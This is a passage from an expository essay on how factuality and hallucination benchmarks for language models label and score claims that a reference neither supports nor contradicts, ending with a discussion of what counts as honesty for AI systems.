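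F1@K, which SAFE's developers introduced and Song and colleagues adopted, builds the number of claims into the score. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a response, *N* the number of all its claims, and *K* a target number of supported claims. Then

*P = S / N* and *R = min(S / K, 1)*

*F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)*

with a score of 0 if nothing is supported. *P* is factual precision. *R* stands in for recall, the share of the desired information that the response contains. Their harmonic mean, *F1*, is low if either of them is low.

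| Answer | Factual precision | F1@6 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Only the six supported claims | 100% | 100% | 75% | 46% |
| Only "Bush was American" | 100% | 29% | 18% | 10% |

The one-claim answer no longer scores highest. The formula still counts unsupported claims as errors, but adding a claim can raise the score even if the claim is less likely to be supported. As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*N* + *K*). Adding an eleventh claim to the ten-claim answer raises factual precision, on average, only if the claim has a better than 60% chance of being supported. The threshold falls to 30% for F1@10 and 20% for F1@20. Once a response has *K* supported claims, further claims help only if they raise its precision.

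The choice of *K*, the target number of claims, can change the results greatly. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target of 64 claims and 66.4 with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. According to *HalluLens*, SAFE's developers based *K* on the length of answer that people prefer. Song and colleagues instead set it to the median number of claims in all the models' responses to the same kind of prompt, so a model's score depends partly on which other models they tested.

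Recall in this sense only counts supported facts. Min and colleagues include a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Adding any other supported fact about her would raise F1@K as much as adding the missing explanation.

### Schemes with three labels

*FEVER*, a dataset by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), introduced the label "not enough info" to automatic fact-checking. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by taking sentences from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Other annotators then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that justified their choice. "Not enough info" meant that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim.

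The guidelines suggested spending two or three minutes on each claim, which is little time to support such a strong statement. When experts later searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of claims, the ordinary annotators turned out to have found only 72% of the relevant sentences. Some claims may therefore carry the label because the annotators stopped searching too soon.

Thorne and colleagues told annotators to be cautious about labeling a claim as refuted. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but this does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. The right label was "not enough info" unless there was more explicit evidence, such as a sentence showing that Canada had denied her citizenship. Annotators were not to fill the gap with their own knowledge.

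SciHal 2025, a competition to detect errors in the answers of AI research assistants, has the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "unverifiable". A second part of the competition divides these into eight labels, including one for wrong numbers and separate ones for unverifiable claims that are related or unrelated to the source. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), by the team that won the first part, reports that annotators applied even the three labels inconsistently. When a claim's content was missing from the source, they sometimes labelled it "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", with nearly identical justifications. The test set was hard by design, because it contained only claims on which an expert and a model had at first disagreed. Still, a third label separates unsupported claims from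 false ones only if annotators know how to tell them apart.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, use the words differently again. Their labels are "supported", "unsupported" and "undecidable", but by "unsupported" they mean incorrect, and a claim that the search results don't settle is "undecidable". They give such a claim half the weight of an error:

*H = (incorrect + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all checkable claims)*

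A lower score is better. The answer about Bush gets (1 + 1.5) / √10, or 0.79. Undecidable claims get half weight as a compromise, because they may be accurate but out of date, true but hard to find, or plausible combinations of facts that nobody has confirmed. The researchers chose the square root so that errors in long answers would still show. As a result, *H* is not an error rate, and an answer twice as long with the same proportions of each label gets a worse score, 1.12, although its claims are no less reliable.

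How a scheme treats undecidable claims can also affect which model looks better. In the researchers' tests, Llama 3.1 405B did no better than the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and sometimes did worse. They attributed this to the larger model's more subjective style, which left more of its claims undecidable.

Saeed and Razniewski publish several figures instead of choosing one weight. They label claims "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient" and report the share of each, along with what they call precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and refuted ones, as in the 86% rule. For the answer about Bush, the figures would be 60% true, 10% false, 30% unverifiable and 86% precision. In their main test, Wikipedia refuted only about one claim in a hundred, so nearly all of the gap between their true rate and 100% came from claims Wikipedia did not mention.

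Later users of a dataset can still discard the third label. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of programs that check whether a text is consistent with its source, reuses the FEVER data but counts supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. A program that labels the claim about Shakira's citizenship "inconsistent" is therefore scored as correct, though the same answer would be an error under FEVER's original labels.

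### Schemes with more labels

A three-label scheme has no suitable label for a claim on which sources disagree. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for its 4,568 claims that journalists had checked. The label also covers claims that are technically true but misleading because they leave out important context. About 6% of the training claims received it, and 9% were labelled "not enough evidence". Both shares would probably differ for a language model's claims, because journalists haven't selected them. The four labels are still in use, for example in *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system built on small models.

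Schlichtkrull and colleagues also let annotators reason further than Thorne and colleagues did. Suppose someone claims that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows that only 33% had been by 31 January. An annotator may conclude that the claim is false, because such a jump in one day is unlikely. Under Thorne and colleagues' rule for Shakira, the annotator would have to answer "not enough info". Both datasets have a similar label for claims that the evidence does not settle, but the same claim and evidence can receive that label in one dataset and not in the other.

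*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduced FAVA, a system for finding and correcting errors, with six types of error: entity, relation, contradictory, invented, subjective and unverifiable. No document refutes an "invented" or "unverifiable" claim, so a grader chooses between the two labels by the likely reason that documents don't mention it. A grader who labels a made-up court case "invented" judges that the case does not exist.

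Graders may disagree about whether the reference covers a claim. *PFME* (2024) objects that the labels "invented", "subjective" and "unverifiable" have no standard criteria. A model can still learn to reproduce them. In *FRED* (2025), a small model trained for the task reached F1 scores of 93.6 for invented content and 90.3 for unverifiable content on FAVA's data. These scores measure agreement with the existing labels, so they don't resolve *PFME*'s objection.

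Other researchers have divided support. Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts*, use six labels:

- fully supported;
- inferentially supported, if the evidence supports the claim only with some background knowledge;
- partially supported, if the evidence supports the main point but not every detail;
- fully refuted;
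- inferentially refuted;
- not enough information.

If a document says that the fighter Bob Sapp comes from the United States, the claim that he comes from Colorado is partially supported. Under FEVER's rules, it would be "not enough info", and a two-way scheme would count it as an error. Min and colleagues considered a label for partial support but rejected it as too subjective, preferring to split sentences into smaller claims, one for the country and one for the state.

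"Not enough information" was the most common label in the Japanese data, applied to 56% of the pairs based on quiz questions and 77% of those based on chats. The researchers paired each claim with about six documents and labelled every pair separately, so a claim could get this label in five pairs and be fully supported in the sixth. The figures therefore don't show that most of the claims were impossible to check.

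### When outside facts break the instruction

How a scheme should score a claim the reference does not mention also depends on what the user asked for. If a user asks who Vannevar Bush was, the claim that he studied at Tufts is useful even if the grader's dictionary omits it. If the user asks for a summary of a dictionary entry that omits it, the same claim is a mistake because it misrepresents the entry.

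*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the second kind of task. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. One prompt supplies a text about economic systems and asks which famous economists it mentions. If the text doesn't mention Keynes, an answer that lists him is false, just as a quotation attributed to a judgment is false if the judgment doesn't contain it.

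Three models grade each response. After testing seven sets of instructions, the researchers gave two of the graders a version that asks for a label on every sentence:

- "supported", if the document entails the sentence;
- "unsupported", if it does not;
- "contradictory", if it shows the sentence to be false;
- "no_rad", if the sentence needs no source, as with greetings and opinions.

The sample document states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is therefore labeled contradictory, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is labeled unsupported. Graders must choose "unsupported" unless the evidence for another verdict is indisputable, and they may use outside knowledge only if it is trivial.

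The final verdict reduces these four labels to two. A response is accurate only if every sentence that needs support has it, so one unsupported sentence fails the whole response just as a contradiction would. The answer about Bush would get 0, and so would an answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim. This standard makes sense when a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract and has to rely on every line, but it would be harsh for an open question.

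Such a strict rule rewards a model for saying as little as possible. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could answer that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports. The same graders also judge whether a response deals with the request, and Jacovi and colleagues count it as inaccurate if all three find that it doesn't. This check lowered the models' scores by one to five percentage points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Because all three graders must agree, only the most evasive responses fail it.

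The version in use since December 2025 has the same prompts and two-stage method. *The FACTS Leaderboard* replaces the three graders with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changes their instructions.

### When the model supplies the reference

In the schemes described so far, the researchers choose the reference, but Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, has the model choose it. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a model playing the user asks two further questions after each one. Except in programming, the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic grader looks up the source and reads it, including the full text of PDFs.

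The grader checks whether the cited work exists and the citation details are right, and whether the work supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A true claim would also fail if the cited paper didn't mention it.

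This puts the burden of proof on the speaker. It also makes an omission from the source more informative, because a model that picks its own source should pick one that contains the claim. If the cited source doesn't mention the claim, there is a problem with either the claim or the citation.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, failed on 60% of claims on average without web search and on 30% with it. (For programming, the figure is the share of responses with an error.) The two checks gave very different results on the questions about research papers:

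| Model | Citation wrong | Cited work doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search nearly eliminated wrong citations, but the models still often attributed claims to real papers that didn't contain them, partly because they couldn't open PDFs from the search results. These figures don't measure how often the claims were false, since some of the failed claims may be true but have the wrong source.

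For programming, Fan and colleagues dropped the citations and looked for software packages and functions that don't exist. As with the court register, a package name that no search turns up is almost certainly invented, because a public package that people can install has to be listed somewhere.

### What the extraction step leaves out

A grader labels only the claims extracted from the answer in an earlier step, usually by another model. The extraction can change the score as much as the choice of labels does.

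The score also depends on how the extractor handles hedged statements. Saeed and Razniewski instruct theirs to avoid opinions and hedging. If the answer about Bush had said only that he "may have" gone to Yale, studied at Tufts and proposed the committee, an extractor that skips hedged sentences would extract seven claims instead of ten. Factual precision would rise from 60% to 86%, the same as under the rule that leaves out unsupported claims. An extractor that deleted "may have" but kept the claims would leave the score at 60%, giving the model no credit for hedging.

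Extractors can also produce too many claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Adding two similarly trivial claims to the answer about Bush, such as that Everett is a place, would raise its factual precision from 60% to 67%.

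Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting a sentence into claims has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract the claim that California exists. Their method, Claimify, has three steps. A model first removes whatever nobody could verify, such as the word "iconic" in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". It then looks for ambiguity, and finally splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

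If the context doesn't resolve an ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. For example, a sentence may credit AI with progress in clean energy and farming at two companies without making clear whether both companies made both kinds of progress. Claimify dropped at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason with any of the models tested. Dropping them avoids judging claims that the answer never made, but it also means a vague sentence can't lower the score.

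Missing context can lead a grader to label a claim false when nothing contradicts the original sentence. Suppose an answer states that John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A grader might then find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and label the claim false.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sort an answer into facts, claims, instructions, questions, disclaimers and other types, and check only the facts and claims. Fan and colleagues extract only claims that come with a citation. Their prompt asks for citations, but statements the model leaves uncited are left out of the hallucination rate. To compare two models fairly, a reader therefore needs to know how many claims each score is based on and what the extractor removed.

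### Two labels or three?

The best reason to count unmentioned claims as errors is that it protects readers who can't check the details from inventions that nobody can refute. Suppose the model adds ten made-up details about Bush's breakfasts. No source will contradict them, so a score that counts only contradictions as errors rises from 90% to 95%, while factual precision, which also counts unmentioned claims as errors, falls from 60% to 30%.

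Two labels are also simpler to apply. In some samples, contradictions are too rare for a separate label to add much. Song and colleagues found nine in 320 claims, too few to test an automatic grader on. SciHal's annotators were inconsistent in separating "contradicted" from "unsupported" claims, and those mistakes don't affect the score if the two labels are merged.

But a developer needs to know whether the reference contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it. If the reference contradicts the claim, the model is probably wrong. If the reference doesn't mention it, the next step is to check another reference, and the model may turn out to be right. A score that combines the two cases also makes models look worse on subjects the reference covers badly, even if they are just as accurate there.

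How well a scheme protects readers from unsupported claims depends on how heavily its score penalizes them, and a scheme with three labels can penalize them as heavily as errors. Researchers who record three labels can calculate factual precision afterwards, but those who record only "not supported" have to check the claims again to find out what was wrong with them. Min and colleagues had to do this by hand to learn why PerplexityAI scored so low even though it could search the web.

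## How often are unsupported claims true, and can graders tell them from false ones?

Most researchers stop checking a claim once they find that the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. Even large audits therefore tend to report how many claims are unsupported, but not how many of those are true.

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski collected about 1.3 million articles written by three models. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them, starting with Vannevar Bush and moving on to the subjects that each article linked to. The researchers drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each. A program then fetched evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording couldn't influence what it found, and GPT-4.1 nano compared the claims with that evidence.

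For the 567 subjects with a Wikipedia page, the researchers checked claims against the full page. They also checked claims against up to three pages per subject from a list of 133 vetted websites, including Britannica, government sites and news agencies.

| GPT-5-mini's articles | Reference | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subjects with a Wikipedia page (567) | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
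| Random subjects with usable web pages (779) | Websites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Only those without a Wikipedia page (311) | Websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
| Subjects with much-edited Wikipedia pages (1,000) | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| The same 1,000 subjects | Websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Small test run (500) | Wikipedia | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |

The 57.6% concerns different subjects from the 30.5%, the ones without a Wikipedia page, so it isn't a recheck of the same claims. The websites left another 41.8% of the claims about those subjects unsupported. The researchers came closest to a recheck with the much-edited subjects, where they compared the articles' claims with both references. Wikipedia left 13.3% unsupported and the websites left 23.0%. These are separate totals, so they don't show how many of the claims left unsupported by one reference could have been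 settled by the other.

### What the low contradiction rate shows

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the missing support is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem", mainly because Wikipedia contradicted so few claims. That would follow if Wikipedia contradicted most false claims, but it would also contradict few claims if GPT-5-mini had invented details that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

How many of the unsupported claims are true depends on the contradiction rate *d*, the probability that the reference contradicts a false claim. Suppose Wikipedia has no errors and *d* is 10%. The 1.2% of claims that it contradicted would then be a tenth of all the false ones, so 12% of GPT-5-mini's claims would be false and 10.8% would be both false and unsupported. That leaves 19.7 of the 30.5 percentage points for true claims, or 65%. Other values give very different results:

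| Contradiction rate *d* | False claims, as a share of all claims | Unsupported claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 94% |
| 20% | 6% | 84% |
| 10% | 12% | 65% |
| 5% | 24% | 25% |

The published shares are consistent with every row. To tell which row is right, someone would have to write false claims of the same kind about the same subjects and count how many of them Wikipedia contradicts.

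The researchers also cite a drop in support as GPT-5-mini moved away from Bush. Wikipedia supported 94% of its claims about subjects one link away and 56% about subjects six links away, while the contradicted share never rose above 2%. They infer that the model stayed reliable and Wikipedia had too little information to support its claims. Pages on obscure subjects are probably shorter, which would explain the loss of support. But a shorter page also contradicts fewer false claims, so the number of false claims could grow while the contradicted share stays steady.

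Two other results suggest that some of the unsupported claims are false. On 1,000 subjects that all three models wrote about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama 3.3 70B's. The claims were checked against the same pages, so gaps in Wikipedia can't explain the difference unless Llama chose more obscure facts. Llama also had more contradicted claims.

The second result is that contradicted and unsupported claims mostly rose and fell together across the eight ways of prompting GPT-5-mini that the researchers tried in the small test run. Both became more common when the model reasoned longer before writing, which the researchers attribute to speculative detail, and less common when it first wrote itself a fact sheet. If the unsupported claims were just true facts missing from Wikipedia, there would be no obvious reason for them to rise and fall with the contradicted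 ones.

The test run is also a reason to be cautious about the headline figure of 30.5% unsupported claims. With the same settings as the main run, only 6% of the test run's claims were unsupported. Each test run stopped after 5,000 articles, so its subjects were probably closer to Bush and better known. That can't fully explain the difference, because even two links from Bush, 14.4% of claims in the main run were unsupported. The contradicted share was also four times higher in the test run, so the grader may have separated contradicted from unsupported claims differently.

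### What the human check tested

A human annotator reviewed 99 of GPT-4.1 nano's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "insufficient" ones. The paper also reports that the annotator gave only 24 "refuted" labels in total, which can't be right if the annotator agreed with 27 of the grader's. In a smaller check on web evidence, agreement was again lowest for "refuted", at 70%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to cases where it was unclear whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

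The annotator read the same evidence as the grader, so the check shows that GPT-4.1 nano usually read the evidence correctly, but not whether a claim labelled "insufficient" was true. Others could investigate this using a larger set of 20,092 claims that Saeed and Razniewski have put online with the verdict on each.

### Studies that looked further

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined unsupported claims in 800 news summaries written by BART, an early summarization model. They looked for names, dates and numbers that a reader couldn't infer from the article, then searched for them elsewhere. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", for example, but the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

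Of 862 such additions, 441 (51%) were correct. Cao and colleagues labelled an addition "non-factual" if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it, so the actual share of correct additions may be higher.

In 2024, the developers of SAFE, the grader that uses Google, compared its verdicts on about 16,000 claims with the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected using Wikipedia. The two disagreed on 28% of the claims. The developers researched 100 of these disagreements using the whole internet, and found SAFE right in 76 and the human labels right in 19. The disagreements went in both directions, so this doesn't give a truth rate for unsupported claims, but it does show that a careful human label based on one reference is a poor substitute for finding out whether a claim is true.

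The figure for more recent summaries is close to Cao and colleagues'. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, including GPT-5. When the source document didn't support a sentence, the annotators searched the web. About 8% of all sentences followed from the document only with outside facts, and about 11% had no support even then. Outside sources therefore confirmed about 42% of the sentences that the document neither implied nor contradicted (8 of every 19).

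The answer also depends on which model wrote the summary. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, meaning contradicted or without any support, while 15% were ambiguous or needed outside facts. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, wrote unfaithful sentences 29% of the time. Without other information about an unsupported sentence, a reader has better reason to believe it if it came from GPT-5 than from Qwen3-8B.

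These percentages don't apply to everything that a two-label scheme would call "not supported". *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 statements that a grader had flagged in summaries by capable models. Only 17 brought in outside information, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. Most of the others were errors in handling the document, and checking other sources would rarely show them to be true.

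Even a thorough search doesn't settle every claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten web pages, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. They still labelled 29% "not enough info", although they had at least one page to read for all but two of the claims.

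Of the claims they could settle, 21% were false, compared with less than 2% in *LLMpedia*'s main test. The models probably made more mistakes on these questions, but government agencies and newspapers also publish corrections of popular rumours, so a false claim is more likely to be contradicted. *LLMpedia*'s low contradiction rate therefore may not hold for other subjects.

### Agreement between graders

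All of these figures depend on graders applying the labels consistently. When Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual, a change of grader moved the scores more than any of the methods did. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tested how far two graders agree on Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from comments on the discussion site Reddit. They split its answers into claims and gave 2,000 of them to two automatic graders: MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, and GPT-4o-mini. Each grader compared the claims with three sets of comments:

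- those that the answer quoted;
- those that it listed as sources but didn't quote;
- the eight most similar comments from the same discussions that the answer neither quoted nor listed.

MiniCheck found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini for 11.0%. The full results follow from the 8.7% that both flagged:

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported | Total |
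|---|---|---|---|
| **MiniCheck: unsupported** | 8.7% | 20.1% | 28.8% |
| **MiniCheck: supported** | 2.3% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| **Total** | 11.0% | 89.0% | 100% |

The graders agreed on 8.7% + 68.9%, or 77.6%, of the claims. That sounds respectable, but two graders who both call most claims supported will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each grader handed out its labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Here *pₑ* is 0.288 × 0.110 + 0.712 × 0.890, or about 0.665. Kappa is therefore (0.776 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665), or 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

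Much of the disagreement comes from MiniCheck being stricter. It flagged about four in five of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged, but GPT-4o-mini flagged only three in ten of the claims that MiniCheck flagged. Because the two graders flag claims at such different rates, kappa could not have been higher than 0.47 even if MiniCheck had flagged every claim that GPT-4o-mini did.

Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42, which they call moderate, for comments that the answer quoted, and 0.09 for comments that it neither quoted nor listed. Comments in the second group probably often discuss the right topic without quite stating the claim, which leaves more to the grader's judgement. Kappa can also be low because one label is rare. If two graders each flag 5% of claims and never the same ones, they agree on 90% of claims, but kappa is slightly below zero.

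The researchers treat neither rate as the true one, and focus on the 8.7% that both graders flagged. The true rate could be lower still, because two models can make the same mistake. The order of the topics varied less between graders than the rates did, and both graders flagged the most claims in answers about finance.

People don't always do better. Cao and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.81, using a version of the statistic for more than two people. But when Masano and colleagues had two annotators compare Japanese claims with retrieved documents, kappa was 0.48 for claims from quiz answers and 0.34 for claims from chats. Cao and colleagues' annotators judged single names and numbers with four labels and could search the web. Masano and colleagues' annotators had six labels to choose from, and some of those depended on how much inference to allow.

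The annotators in the Japanese study had particular trouble separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones. In the quiz data, the first annotator chose one of the two "refuted" labels 241 times, and the second agreed that the document refuted the claim in 120 of those cases. In the chat data, the second annotator agreed in only 36 of 215 such cases and chose "not enough information" in 141. A third person settled the disagreements, so the final labels may be more reliable than these figures suggest, but contradicted claims were so rare that a few doubtful decisions could change the count considerably.

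One example is the claim that producers make *mentaiko*, a Japanese delicacy, from Alaska pollock milt. According to the document, they make it from the roe, and the milt is described separately as an affordable food. A reader who takes this as a full account of *mentaiko* will conclude that the claim is false, but a stricter reader will point out that the document doesn't rule out making it from milt too.

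### The gray zone of background knowledge

Two equally careful graders can disagree about whether a document supports a claim because one knows more about the subject. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a news story reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will call this supported, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who has never watched golf will find nothing about the Masters in those lines.

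Ding and colleagues created the label "out-dependent" for such sentences. A sentence is out-dependent if it doesn't follow from the document alone but does follow from the document and outside knowledge together. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact. This makes their decisions easier to check than if they had been told to allow "common sense", which varies from person to person.

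The researchers also re-examined labels from FaithBench, an earlier collection of summaries. One document described the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gave the year as 2014. All the original annotators called the summary consistent with the document, but working out the year requires outside knowledge. Another document mentioned an explosion at a factory in July 2013, and the summary called it the factory's most recent one. The document doesn't rule out a later explosion, and two of three annotators had marked the sentence "questionable".

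Automatic graders missed most out-dependent sentences, usually labeling them supported. They may have filled in the missing fact from memory. When GPT-5 had the web pages that the annotators had used, its "out-dependent" labels were more often right, but it didn't find more of these sentences.

Masano and colleagues found the same problem with inferences. According to one of their documents, the Great Fire of Meireki burned many houses and the main enclosure of Edo Castle. Whether that fully supports the claim that the fire "burned down Edo" depends on how literally the annotator takes the phrase. Another document mentions an industrial region called the Rust Belt and later lists states with many car factories, without saying that those states are in the Rust Belt. One annotator may make the connection and mark a claim about the region's car industry as supported, while another chooses "not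 enough information".

A stricter standard of support can lower a score a great deal. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up clinical claims with exact quotations. For most models, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of the claims. The share with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across models.

### Three causes of a false "unsupported"

A grader can label a true claim "unsupported" because the reference is incomplete, the search missed the relevant passage, or the grader misread it. The label is the same in all three cases, but a checker needs a different test for each.

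A claim can be unsupported because the reference is incomplete and doesn't contain the fact at all. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a memo stating that Home Depot's customers spent $89.11 per purchase on average. None of the company documents given to the checker contained a matching figure, so "unsupported" was the correct label for those documents. It becomes a mistake only if someone reads it as a sign that the figure is wrong. Checking the figure itself requires another reference, such as the company's quarterly results.

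When retrieval fails, the reference contains the fact but the grader never sees it. *LLMpedia*'s Wikipedia check fetched only the page about the subject, so a film role that appears on the film's page but not the actor's would count as unsupported. Niwa and colleagues discarded PDFs, although government agencies publish many reports in that format. Some of Masano and colleagues' documents had damaged text, such as "-uglena" in place of "Euglena", or headings and sentences run together. A longer search of the same reference can reveal these mistakes.

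Niwa and colleagues' rule for combining labels allows for missed evidence. If one annotator finds a passage that supports or refutes the claim and the other two choose "not enough info", the claim gets the first annotator's label. This makes sense because one good passage is better evidence than two failed searches, but it also means that one annotator's misreading can override two correct answers.

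Misreading happens after the right passage has reached the grader. *LLMpedia*'s human check tests for this, because the annotator had the same text as the model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a grader that misread evidence because of how its makers combined its scores. An inference model gave each retrieved sentence a probability of supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the program then compared only the first two. In one case, 96% of the probability was on "neither", and the rest leaned towards support, but not quite enough to pass the threshold. The program returned "not enough evidence", although the correct label was "support".

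The same flaw more often led the program to mislabel unsupported claims. Of 1,025 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", the program called 447 supported and 531 contradicted. For most of these mistakes, the inference model had put over 90% of the probability on "neither", but the program discarded that information. Large language models given the same task were right about 79% to 84% of the time on the dataset these claims came from, compared with 27% for this program.

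Language models can also mistake missing information for a contradiction. Masano and colleagues gave GPT-4o the claim that Dostoevsky wrote *Fathers and Sons*, along with a document listing several of his works. It sometimes answered that the document refuted the claim, only because the title wasn't on the list. The claim is false, since Turgenev wrote the novel, but an incomplete list can't show that.

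### Detecting inventions without another reference

Looking up every unsupported claim takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to spot the false ones from the model's own probabilities. Cao and colleagues measured the probability of each name or number with and without the source article, then trained a simple classifier on those two values and on whether the word appeared in the article. It labelled names and numbers as factual or non-factual with 91% accuracy. About 85% of them were factual, so labelling them all factual would have been about 85% accurate. The classifier improved on that, but the 91% figure exaggerates how well it detected invented names and numbers.

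*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) uses a similar comparison to judge whole sentences. A model calculates the average log-probability of a sentence's words with the retrieved documents in its input, then without them. If the documents make little difference, the method flags the sentence as probably unsupported. On one set of answers, the method rated a randomly chosen bad sentence as more suspicious than a good one 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the scoring model. A language model asked to judge each sentence directly was more accurate, but needed about 47 times as much computing power as the smallest scoring model.

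Bouke's method tests whether a sentence depends on the documents, which he explicitly distinguishes from whether it is true. A correct fact that a model learned in training and a detail that it made up can both be as probable without the documents as with them. The method did worst on short factual questions, where the scoring model often gave the answer a high probability even without the documents, so an answer the documents supported could look unsupported.

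## Is it dishonest to assert what one cannot support?

When a grader labels a claim unsupported, the label describes how a text relates to a reference. An accusation of dishonesty is about the speaker. The two can come apart, as in these four statements about Vannevar Bush, each made by a model without any hedge:

- A lucky guess. The model has learned nothing about Bush's education, picks a university close to his birthplace and states that he studied at Tufts, which is true.
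- A well-grounded claim. Many reliable texts in the training data report that Bush proposed the National Defense Research Committee in 1940, and the model repeats it.
- An invention. The model again has nothing to go on, and states that Bush was an undergraduate at Yale because such sentences are common in biographies of eminent Americans.
- A sincere error. The model learned from a misprint in a respectable book that Bush was born in 1891, and repeats it.

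The short dictionary entry on Bush contains nothing about the first three and contradicts the fourth, so all four count as errors under factual precision. Few people would call all four dishonest, and philosophers, lawyers and AI developers disagree about what is dishonest.

### Saying only what one believes

On the most familiar standard, an honest speaker asserts only what they believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, apply it to machines and set honesty beside two related properties. For every statement *S*:

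- a truthful system states *S* only if *S* is true;
- an honest system states *S* only if it believes *S*;
- an undeluded system believes *S* only if *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that is merely honest can still state falsehoods, as the misprinted birth year shows. A system that has no beliefs and never makes a statement is honest, undeluded and truthful, so Evans and colleagues also want a system to be likely to state a truth when someone asks about it.

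They also describe honest systems as ones that never contradict their own beliefs, which is a weaker requirement. Someone who has no idea where Bush studied and answers "Yale" contradicts none of their beliefs, but asserts something they don't believe. The invented answer is therefore dishonest under the formal definition but acceptable under the looser one.

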